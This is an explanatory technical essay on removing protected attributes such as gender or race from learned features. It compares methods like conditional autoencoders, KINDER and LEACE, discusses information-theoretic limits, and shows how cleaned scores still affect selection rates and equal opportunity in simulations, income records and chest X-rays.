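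For example, suppose Z consists of Z₁ and |Z₂|, where Z₁ and Z₂ are the pair of features whose product has the sign S. Given Z, Z₂ is equally likely to be positive or negative, so S is too, and Z is independent of S. But a decoder that receives both Z and S can recover the sign of Z₂ and rebuild both features exactly.

The theory assumes that X = f(U, S), where U stands for everything about the person other than S. It also assumes that U is independent of S and that different pairs (U, S) never give the same X. Under these assumptions, Simai and colleagues prove that if the decoder rebuilds X perfectly and Z is independent of S, then Z holds as much information about X as any S-independent function of X can. They also prove that if reconstruction is only approximate, one can still recover U approximately from Z and S, provided that small changes in X never correspond to large changes in U.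 Neither result shows that training will meet these conditions.

The assumption that different pairs never give the same X implies that X reveals S with certainty. This is nearly true of the biographies, since probes recover gender from the original vectors more than 99% of the time, but it is false for height, because a man and a woman can both be 170 cm tall.

The other assumption, that U is independent of S, is often false too. To test what happens when it fails, Simai and colleagues simulated three hidden features and made S depend on the first to varying degrees. Recovery of S from Z stayed near chance throughout. The two features unrelated to S survived almost intact, but the first became harder to predict from Z as its link with S grew stronger, because removing S necessarily removes some of that feature.

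On the biographies with BERT vectors, where guessing the commoner gender is right 53.7% of the time, they report these approximate results:

| Method | Gender recovered | Profession predicted |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | over 99% | 81% |
| Obliviator without profession labels | 56% | 56% |
| Obliviator with profession labels | 56% | 61% |
| Conditional autoencoder, without profession labels | 56% | 74% |

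The autoencoder also did better with vectors from three other language models, although gender recovery was still about 63% with LLaMA. Each method's results come from the best of five training runs, so a typical run would probably do worse.

The comparison also depends on who runs Obliviator. Akbari and colleagues reported only a mild loss for DeepSeek vectors when Obliviator could use profession labels. In Simai and colleagues' runs, profession could be predicted correctly from Obliviator's vectors at most about 70% of the time at near-complete removal, compared with about 85% for the original vectors. The autoencoder's vectors reached 76%.

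Other probes gave similar figures for the biographies. A nearest-neighbour classifier recovered gender 56.8% of the time, and a support vector machine 54.3%. On one of the tweet datasets, where chance is 50.1%, the nearest-neighbour classifier reached 57.3% but a neural network only 52.9%.

Simai and colleagues also ran permutation tests on the two tweet datasets, with 20 separate samples at each size. If Z and race were independent, about one sample in 20 would give a significant result.

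| People per sample | Original BERT vectors | Autoencoder, mentions dataset | Autoencoder, sentiment dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The cleaned features still depend on race, but much more weakly. HSIC fell by a factor of at least 84 on one dataset and 67 on the other. When there is no dependence, chance variation in HSIC shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, so a test needs many times more people to detect the remaining dependence. An auditor with 1,000 people would have missed it. The training and the tests both use a Gaussian kernel, and a different kernel might detect more.

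In another experiment, they altered a language model's internal vectors with an invertible map that matches the averages and covariances of toxic and non-toxic text. New probes then recovered toxicity 71.3% of the time. The figure rose to 84.9% after the researchers applied the inverse map. Applying an inverse adds no information, so the first probes had missed information that was already in the vectors.

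### Matching the groups' distributions by projection

Saillenfest and Lemberger's density-matching method (2025) looks for a projection of the features after which the groups have the same distribution, not only the same average. If it succeeds, the projected features are independent of S. But a projection can only keep or discard whole directions. In the example with Z₁ and Z₂, the two axes are the only lines on which the two groups have the same distribution. A projection can therefore keep Z₁ or Z₂ but not both, whereas a nonlinear encoder can keep Z₁ and |Z₂|.

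*KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, November 2026) presents a projection method that works with kernel features. The method converts X into random Fourier features and averages them within each group. It then uses a singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the averages differ, and deletes those directions. Once the directions are fixed, the method does not need S for new people. It can also run inside a neural network during training, so that the rest of the network adapts to the deletion.

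When KINDER compares only group averages, it equalises the group means in an approximate Gaussian feature space. For two groups, it deletes the same direction as kernel spectral removal would with the same feature map. KINDER can also compare covariances and higher moments, and delete the directions in which those differ.

The general theorem of Mogharabin and colleagues guarantees only that the groups agree on the chosen statistics after the projection. They present their result as independence of the cleaned features themselves, in contrast with earlier methods whose guarantees cover only certain classifiers, but full independence follows only if the chosen statistics identify the whole distribution. The choice of statistics therefore matters much as the choice of classifier does for other methods, and a finite list of moments is not enough in general, as the earlier three-valued distribution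 showed.

A separate theorem does guarantee full independence, under an affine model. It assumes that each person's features are

A_S V + b_S,

where V is a list of hidden variables independent of S, and the matrix A_S and the vector b_S depend only on the person's group. For any given V, one can compare the features that the two groups' formulas would produce. The method deletes every direction in which they can differ. What remains is the same function of V for both groups, so it is independent of S.

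However, this can delete a lot of information. With a single feature, such as height, only a constant remains if the groups differ in average or spread. The model is more useful when there are hundreds of features and the groups differ along only a few directions.

The same trade-off appears when KINDER compares more moments. In the earlier example, the groups have standard deviations of 1 and 2. If we apply KINDER's steps to the quadratic kernel's features, comparing averages deletes x² and leaves x, as kernel spectral removal did. Comparing covariances as well deletes x too, because its variance differs between the groups. This fully protects S, but every person then has the same features.

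The appendix on higher-order moments reports a milder version of this on real data. Including higher moments reduced the measured dependence and the remaining differences between groups, but moved the features further from their original values.

The main comparisons measure how much a model's performance differs between groups, not whether a probe can recover S. For each profession in the biographies, Mogharabin and colleagues computed the difference between the share of men and the share of women in that profession whom the model identified correctly.

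| Method | Accuracy | Largest gap across professions | Root-mean-square gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 80.9% | 47.3 | 16.2 |
| LEACE | 80.7% | 45.2 | 14.5 |
| Kernelized concept erasure | 79.8% | 49.3 | 16.5 |
| KINDER | 81.9% | 41.5 | 15.2 |

The gaps are in percentage points. KINDER has the lowest maximum gap, but LEACE, which removes only linear information, has a lower root-mean-square gap than KINDER. Both gaps were slightly higher after kernelized concept erasure than with no removal.

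Accuracy rose after KINDER removed information, probably because the random Fourier features let the final classifier use nonlinear functions of the BERT vectors, which it could not do before. If so, the accuracy figures are a poor measure of how much the deletion itself reduces accuracy.

### The least that removal can cost

When X carries information about S, some loss is unavoidable. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues (2025) use information theory to study this limit in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*. Simai and colleagues derive a version of it in a few lines.

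Let H(X) be the entropy of X, the average number of bits needed to specify its value, and let H(X | S) be the number still needed by someone who knows S. The *mutual information* I(X; Z) is the number of bits that Z saves in specifying X. If Z is a function of X and independent of S, then

I(X; Z) = H(X | S) − H(X | Z, S) ≤ H(X | S).

Since H(X | S) = H(X) − I(X; S), removal loses at least I(X; S) bits, the information that X had about S. For a two-valued attribute, this minimum is at most one bit per person. The loss equals this minimum when Z and S together determine X, which is why the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct X from them.

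The example with Z₁ and Z₂ reaches this limit. (The features are continuous, so their entropy is not finite, but one can still count what is lost.)

| What the method deletes | What remains | Group recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The product Z₁Z₂ from the quadratic kernel's features | Z₁ and Z₂ | 100% |
| One feature, by projection | Z₁ | 50% |
| One sign, by a nonlinear encoder | Z₁ and \|Z₂\| | 50% |

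The nonlinear encoder removes exactly one bit, the sign of Z₂, which equals the amount of information the features revealed about S. The projection also removes the magnitude of Z₂, which revealed nothing about S given the rest.

Z cannot always reach this limit. In the earlier example, 40% of one group and 60% of the other had a degree. Knowing whether someone has a degree gives only about 0.03 bits of information about their group, so the formula would allow Z to keep nearly all the information about the degree. But if Z depends only on whether someone has a degree, possibly with some randomness, it can be independent of the group only if it reveals nothing about the degree. Otherwise, people with and without degrees would have different distributions of Z, and so would the two groups, since they have different shares of graduates.

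A method with access to each person's group could do much better by leaving the first group alone and changing a random third of the second group's "yes" answers to "no", so that both groups had 40% "yes". A rich set of features can let an encoder do something similar without a separate record of S, because the encoder can infer S from the features and adjust for it. This is one reason removal can preserve much more in a 768-number text vector than in a single column.

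Keeping the most information about X does not guarantee keeping what is needed for a particular prediction. Suppose that S and an outcome Y both have two values, and that the two groups are equally large. Let p₁ and p₀ be the shares of each group with Y = 1. A prediction that is independent of S must say "1" equally often in both groups, so its accuracy cannot exceed

1 − |p₁ − p₀| / 2.

If 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size have Y = 1, features made independent of group membership can predict Y with at most 70% accuracy, even if the original features determined Y perfectly.

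Akbari and colleagues selected tweets so that race and sentiment were related to varying degrees, then applied Obliviator until probes recovered race about 55% of the time.

| Share of happy tweets in African-American English | Sentiment accuracy before | Sentiment accuracy after | Ceiling under exact independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% | 100% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% | 90% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% | 80% |
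| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% | 70% |

The sad tweets had the opposite proportions. The last column comes from the formula and applies if the test tweets have the same imbalance. Removal caused a loss of less than one percentage point when race and sentiment were unrelated, and almost 15 points when they were strongly related.

The measured accuracies are well below the ceilings, partly because the tweets do not reveal sentiment perfectly. A measured loss is therefore only an upper limit on the loss that removal requires. On the biographies, the autoencoder predicted profession 13 percentage points better than the stronger version of Obliviator when gender was about equally recoverable, so most of Obliviator's 20-point loss was avoidable.

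## What does the remaining dependence do to decisions about people?

Organisations usually turn a score into a decision by comparing it with a threshold. Employers interview job applicants who score above it, and lenders approve loan applicants who do. Groups with the same average score can still have different shares of people above the threshold.

### Equal averages, unequal selection rates

In the normal example of Grünewälder and Khaleghi, X is experience and S is age. With ρ = 0.8, the cleaned square minus its average is

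X² − 0.64S² − 0.36.

People of every age average zero on this score. Suppose an employer selects everyone who scores above 1. At age s, this means everyone with

X² > 1.36 + 0.64s².

At the average age, experience is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.6. The condition requires it to be at least 1.17 from zero, or 1.94 standard deviations, and 5.2% of people meet it. At s = 2, mean experience is 1.6 and the cut-off is 1.98, which is 0.63 standard deviations higher, so 26.3% are above it. The selection rate is five times as high as at the average age, although the average score is the same.

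| Threshold | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 100% | 57% | 53% |
| 0 | 32% | 37% | 43% |
| 1 | 5% | 15% | 26% |

The cause is the conditional variance, which grows with s². People whose scores are more spread out are more likely to pass a high threshold and less likely to pass a low one. The same cleaned score can therefore disadvantage one age group when jobs are scarce and another when they are plentiful.

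Few employers would score people on squared experience, but even a slightly curved score can lead to different selection rates by age. If an employer uses the earlier score x − 0.1x² and selects everyone whose cleaned score is more than 0.5 above the average, it selects 27% of young applicants (s = −2) and 10% of old ones (s = 2).

When a benefit is proportional to the cleaned score, as a bonus might be, groups with equal average scores receive equal average benefits. Average interview chances are also equal if the employer uses a lottery in which each applicant's chance rises linearly with the score, although employers rarely hire this way. The six job applicants had cleaned scores of −3, 15 and 15 in group 0 and 3, 21 and 3 in group 1. If the employer interviews each applicant with probability (score + 3)/24, the probabilities are 0, 0.75 and 0.75 in group 0 and 0.25, 1 and 0.25 in group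 1, so both groups average 50%.

### Demographic parity and equal opportunity

Let D be 1 if the decision is "yes" and 0 if it is "no", and let Y be 1 for people who are qualified, for example because they would repay a loan. Tan, Yeom and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Fair Representations for Kernel Models*, state two common fairness criteria as forms of independence:

- *Demographic parity* requires D to be independent of S, so that every group has the same selection rate.
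- *Equal opportunity* requires D to be independent of S among people with Y = 1, so that qualified people have the same chance of a "yes" in every group.

Because D is 0 or 1, its average is the selection rate, so demographic parity holds exactly when D is mean-independent of S. Cleaning makes the score mean-independent of S, but D, which comes from thresholding the score, may not be. If the cleaned features are fully independent of S, every decision based on them alone satisfies demographic parity, whatever the threshold.

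Neither mean-independence nor full independence guarantees equal opportunity. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another are qualified, and a lender approves half of each group, choosing qualified people first. This satisfies demographic parity but not equal opportunity, because the lender approves only 62.5% of the qualified people in the first group and all of them in the second. A perfect predictor would satisfy equal opportunity while approving 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, which violates demographic parity. The gaps between men and women that KINDER left in each profession, as large as 41.5 points, also violated equal opportunity.

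To obtain equal opportunity, Tan and colleagues carry out the removal only among people with Y = 1. This requires a record of who was qualified, and that record may be biased.

### A constraint on average scores

Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, try to achieve equal opportunity while training a classifier. The gap in approval rates is hard to optimise directly because it jumps whenever someone crosses the threshold. They therefore limit the gap in average scores among qualified people:

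|E[h(X) | Y = 1, S = 1] − E[h(X) | Y = 1, S = 0]| ≤ ε.

In the feature space, the left side is the absolute value of the inner product of h with the difference between the two groups' average feature vectors, where each average includes only qualified people. If ε is zero, h must be perpendicular to that difference, a condition that ordinary training software can handle.

Average scores are only a stand-in for approval rates, and Donini and colleagues bound the error. With a threshold of zero, the gap in approval rates is at most half the gap in average scores plus

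Δ = ½ × the sum over both groups of |E[sign(h(X)) − h(X)]|,

again among qualified people. Δ is small if each group's average score is close to its average decision, with "yes" coded as 1 and "no" as −1.

Δ was around 0.01 on their datasets, but it could be larger on others. The same bound applies to the cleaned square if we subtract the threshold of 1 from it and treat people at s = 0 and s = 2 as the two groups. Δ is then 0.32, so the actual gap of 0.21 is within the bound.

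On five datasets, a nonlinear classifier without the protected attribute as a feature approved qualified people at rates that differed between groups by 9 to 22 percentage points. Adding the constraint reduced these gaps to between 1 and 10 points and lowered accuracy by at most 3 points.

Grünewälder and Khaleghi note that cleaned features satisfy this constraint automatically, but they mean a version without the condition Y = 1. The cleaned square satisfies that version with ε = 0, yet its selection rates were 5% and 26%.

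Cleaning everybody can even violate the original constraint. Suppose qualified people score d points higher on average than unqualified people in both groups. If a share π₁ of group 1 is qualified, and its unqualified members average m₁, the group's average is m₁ + π₁d. The same holds for group 0, so equal group averages require

m₁ − m₀ = −(π₁ − π₀)d.

Qualified people in the two groups differ by the same amount. With shares of 80% and 20%, those in the first group score 0.6d lower than those in the second.

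### Biased grades and true grades

Grünewälder and Khaleghi tested their method on simulated grades for two groups of students. The original grades lie between 1 and 4 and come from the same truncated normal distribution in both groups. Nine in ten students in the first group then lose a point, and nine in ten in the second gain one. The methods learn from these altered grades and from noisy pass-or-fail labels that favour the second group. The true label, which none of the methods is given, is whether the original grade was at least 2.

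They compared three linear classifiers: a standard support vector machine, the method of Donini and colleagues, and a support vector machine trained on cleaned features. Their measure of dependence is half the sum of |P(D = d and S = s) − P(D = d) × P(S = s)| over the four combinations of decision D and group S. When the two groups are equally large, this measure equals half the gap between their selection rates.

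The dependence was close to zero with cleaned features and much higher with the other two methods. Cleaning also gave the lowest error against the true labels.

Error against the biased labels would have been a poor guide, because a classifier that reproduces the biased decisions scores well, while one that recovers the original grades is counted as wrong wherever the grades and labels disagree. Real data usually include only the biased labels. Grünewälder and Khaleghi call the evaluation of fair classifiers an important open problem.

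Much less dependence was left here than with the cleaned square because the classifier is linear and uses the cleaned grade itself, not its square. In the disadvantaged group, nine in ten cleaned grades are 0.1 below the original and the rest are 0.9 above it. In the other group, nine in ten are 0.1 above and the rest are 0.9 below. The two groups therefore have the same average and the same variance. Their distributions still differ because the errors are skewed in opposite directions, but this has little effect on which grades pass a threshold.

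For example, suppose the original grades are normally distributed with mean 2.5 and standard deviation 1 before truncation. With a pass mark of 2, the gap in pass rates is 65 percentage points for the altered grades and less than 1 point for the cleaned ones. Cleaning also reduces the share of students misjudged from 32% to 7%.

The simulation is also favourable to cleaning because both groups have the same distribution of original grades. The entire difference in averages is therefore bias, and subtracting it is the right correction.

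### A test on income records

The published version of the paper adds a test on the Adult census records. The task is to predict whether someone earns over $50,000, and the protected attribute is gender. The last column shows the gap between men and women in the share of actual high earners that the classifier identifies.

| Method | Error | Dependence on gender | Equal-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
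| Linear, standard | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Linear, Donini and colleagues | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Linear, cleaned features | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian, standard | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Gaussian, Donini and colleagues | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Gaussian, cleaned features | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Each method did best on the criterion closest to its own constraint, except that cleaning with the Gaussian kernel also gave the smallest equal-opportunity gap. The theory does not guarantee that result, and cleaning with the linear kernel did not change the gap.

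The dependence measure is at most half the gap in selection rates, so it makes the remaining differences look small. A value of 0.06 means that the rates for men and women still differ by at least about 12 percentage points. Some of that gap may come from errors in the estimated averages, since the training set had only 1,628 people. But with a nonlinear kernel on real data, the decisions are clearly not independent of gender.

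### The price in squared error

In another pair of simulations, Grünewälder and Khaleghi varied how strongly the feature depends on the attribute. S and U are independent and uniform on [−5, 5], and

X = γU + (1 − γ)S.

At γ = 1, X is independent of S, and at γ = 0, X equals S. The outcome Y is X² plus a little noise in one simulation and X² + S² plus the same noise in the other. The simulations use kernel ridge regression with a Gaussian kernel, with 500 people to estimate the averages in 16 cells and another 500 to train the predictor.

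They plotted the errors for each γ, and one can calculate the lowest error that cleaning allows. A cleaned direction is uncorrelated with every function of S, so it cannot predict any of E[Y | S]. The minimum squared error is therefore the variance of E[Y | S] plus the noise variance of 0.1. For Y = X² this is

55.6 × (1 − γ)⁴ + 0.1,

and for Y = X² + S² the factor (1 − γ)⁴ becomes (1 + (1 − γ)²)².

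| γ | Correlation of X and S | Minimum error, Y = X² | Minimum error, Y = X² + S² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 55.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.2 | 60.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 3.6 | 86.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 22.9 | 149.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 55.7 | 222.3 |

Without cleaning, the minimum error for Y = X² is 0.1 throughout, so cleaning causes nearly all of the error in the third column. It does not cause the error of 55.7 at γ = 1 in the last column, because X contains no information about S² at that value of γ. At γ = 0, the cleaned features are constant, so the best prediction is the average outcome. Grünewälder and Khaleghi estimate the errors of that prediction at about 56.2 and 224.8, slightly above the exact values, and report that their method's errors were close to these estimates.

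At γ = 0.5, cleaning removes only 3.5 of the 24.3 variance of X², which seems low for such a strong correlation. The loss is small largely because cleaning keeps the term ½US, which accounts for 71% of the variance of X². The spread of this term grows with |S|, so the cleaned feature still depends on S. Cleaning X under the linear kernel first would leave only U, which is fully independent of S, but no function of U predicts Y with an error below 20.9.

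The simulations also support the earlier conjecture about training on the original features and cleaning only those of new people. This approach did as well as training on cleaned features when S influenced the outcome only through X, but did worse for γ between 0.2 and 0.8 when S also had a direct effect.

### Leakage among people with the same label

Equal opportunity compares people who have the same outcome label. He and colleagues studied how much of an attribute can still be recovered among such people after a method has removed it across the whole population.

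Their main data are 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand, which image models had converted into lists of 768 numbers. The label is whether the X-ray shows a collapsed lung, and the attribute is whether it shows a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. He and colleagues used LEACE to remove information about the tube from the numbers, then trained classifiers on other patients' images to recover it. The figures below are AUCs for one of the image models, where 0.5 is chance.

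| Information used to detect the tube | Before LEACE | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| The diagnosis alone | 0.886 | 0.886 |
| The features alone, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 |
| The features, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 |

The last row shows that the cleaned features reveal something about the protected attribute that the diagnosis does not. If they added nothing to the diagnosis, the AUC there would be 0.5. An auditor who looked at all patients together might miss this, because the features reveal less than the diagnosis in that comparison.

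He and colleagues also tested four image models on 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, from a collection of celebrity photographs. After LEACE, the average AUC among people with the same label was still 0.86 to 0.90. The features kept 92% to 97% of their original advantage over chance.

Stronger removal cannot solve this problem when S and Y are associated. Suppose Z is fully independent of S, and some score based on Z reveals nothing about S among people with the same label. The score then has one distribution for Y = 1 and one for Y = 0, and the groups defined by S mix these distributions in different proportions because S and Y are associated. But independence requires the mixtures to be identical, which is possible only if the two distributions are the same and the score carries no information about Y. He and colleagues prove this, along with a version for averages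 and linear scores. Features that help predict Y must therefore reveal S either in the whole population or among people with the same label.

LEACE made diagnosis less reliable for patients. Before LEACE, a linear detector ranked a collapsed lung above a clear image without a tube 95% of the time if the collapsed lung had a tube, and 89% of the time if it didn't. Afterwards, these figures fell to 61% and 81%. The detector had probably been using the tube as a shortcut, but removing that shortcut left it much less reliable for patients with tubes than for the others.

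He and colleagues also tested subtracting group averages, which is the cleaning formula under the linear kernel. For the same image model, this subtraction raised a neural network's AUC for detecting the tube among patients with the same diagnosis from 0.877 to 0.944. The difference between the overall averages is partly due to the diagnosis. That part is absent among patients who share a diagnosis, so subtracting it creates a new difference among them.

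An alternative version of LEACE, which equalises averages within each diagnosis, raised the linear detector's AUC from 0.731 to 0.865, compared with 0.907 before any removal, but nonlinear recovery of the protected attribute stayed at 0.767. The medical evidence covers a single pair of label and attribute, and only 34 images in each test set had a tube but no collapsed lung, so the exact figures are uncertain, though the proof does not depend on them.

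### Is partial removal worth having?

The case for cleaning in the feature space is mostly practical. The solution is a formula, so there is no adversary to train or risk of training stalling, and it changes the features no more than is needed to make the group averages equal. In the student simulation, the method removed almost all of a large bias. Equal averages may be what an organisation wants if it doesn't share the features, uses a single score, and sets pay or credit limits in proportion to that score.

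The case against cleaning is strongest for yes-or-no decisions under nonlinear kernels, where it guarantees nothing about selection rates. The organisation could check those rates directly and adjust the thresholds, but then cleaning has saved it little work. Releasing the whole cleaned vector is worse, because the recipient may be able to calculate S. For equal opportunity, equalising the groups' overall averages is the wrong target whenever the groups have different shares of qualified people.

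The student grades show why Grünewälder and Khaleghi warn that processing data cannot replace "well-designed experiments". The cleaning formula subtracts the difference between the groups' averages, whatever caused it. If examiners had marked one group down, this restores the original grades, but if one group had received worse teaching, it hides a real difference in what the students know. The recorded grades could be identical in both cases, so the school would need new evidence to tell which had happened. For example, it could have other examiners mark the same papers without knowing who wrote them.
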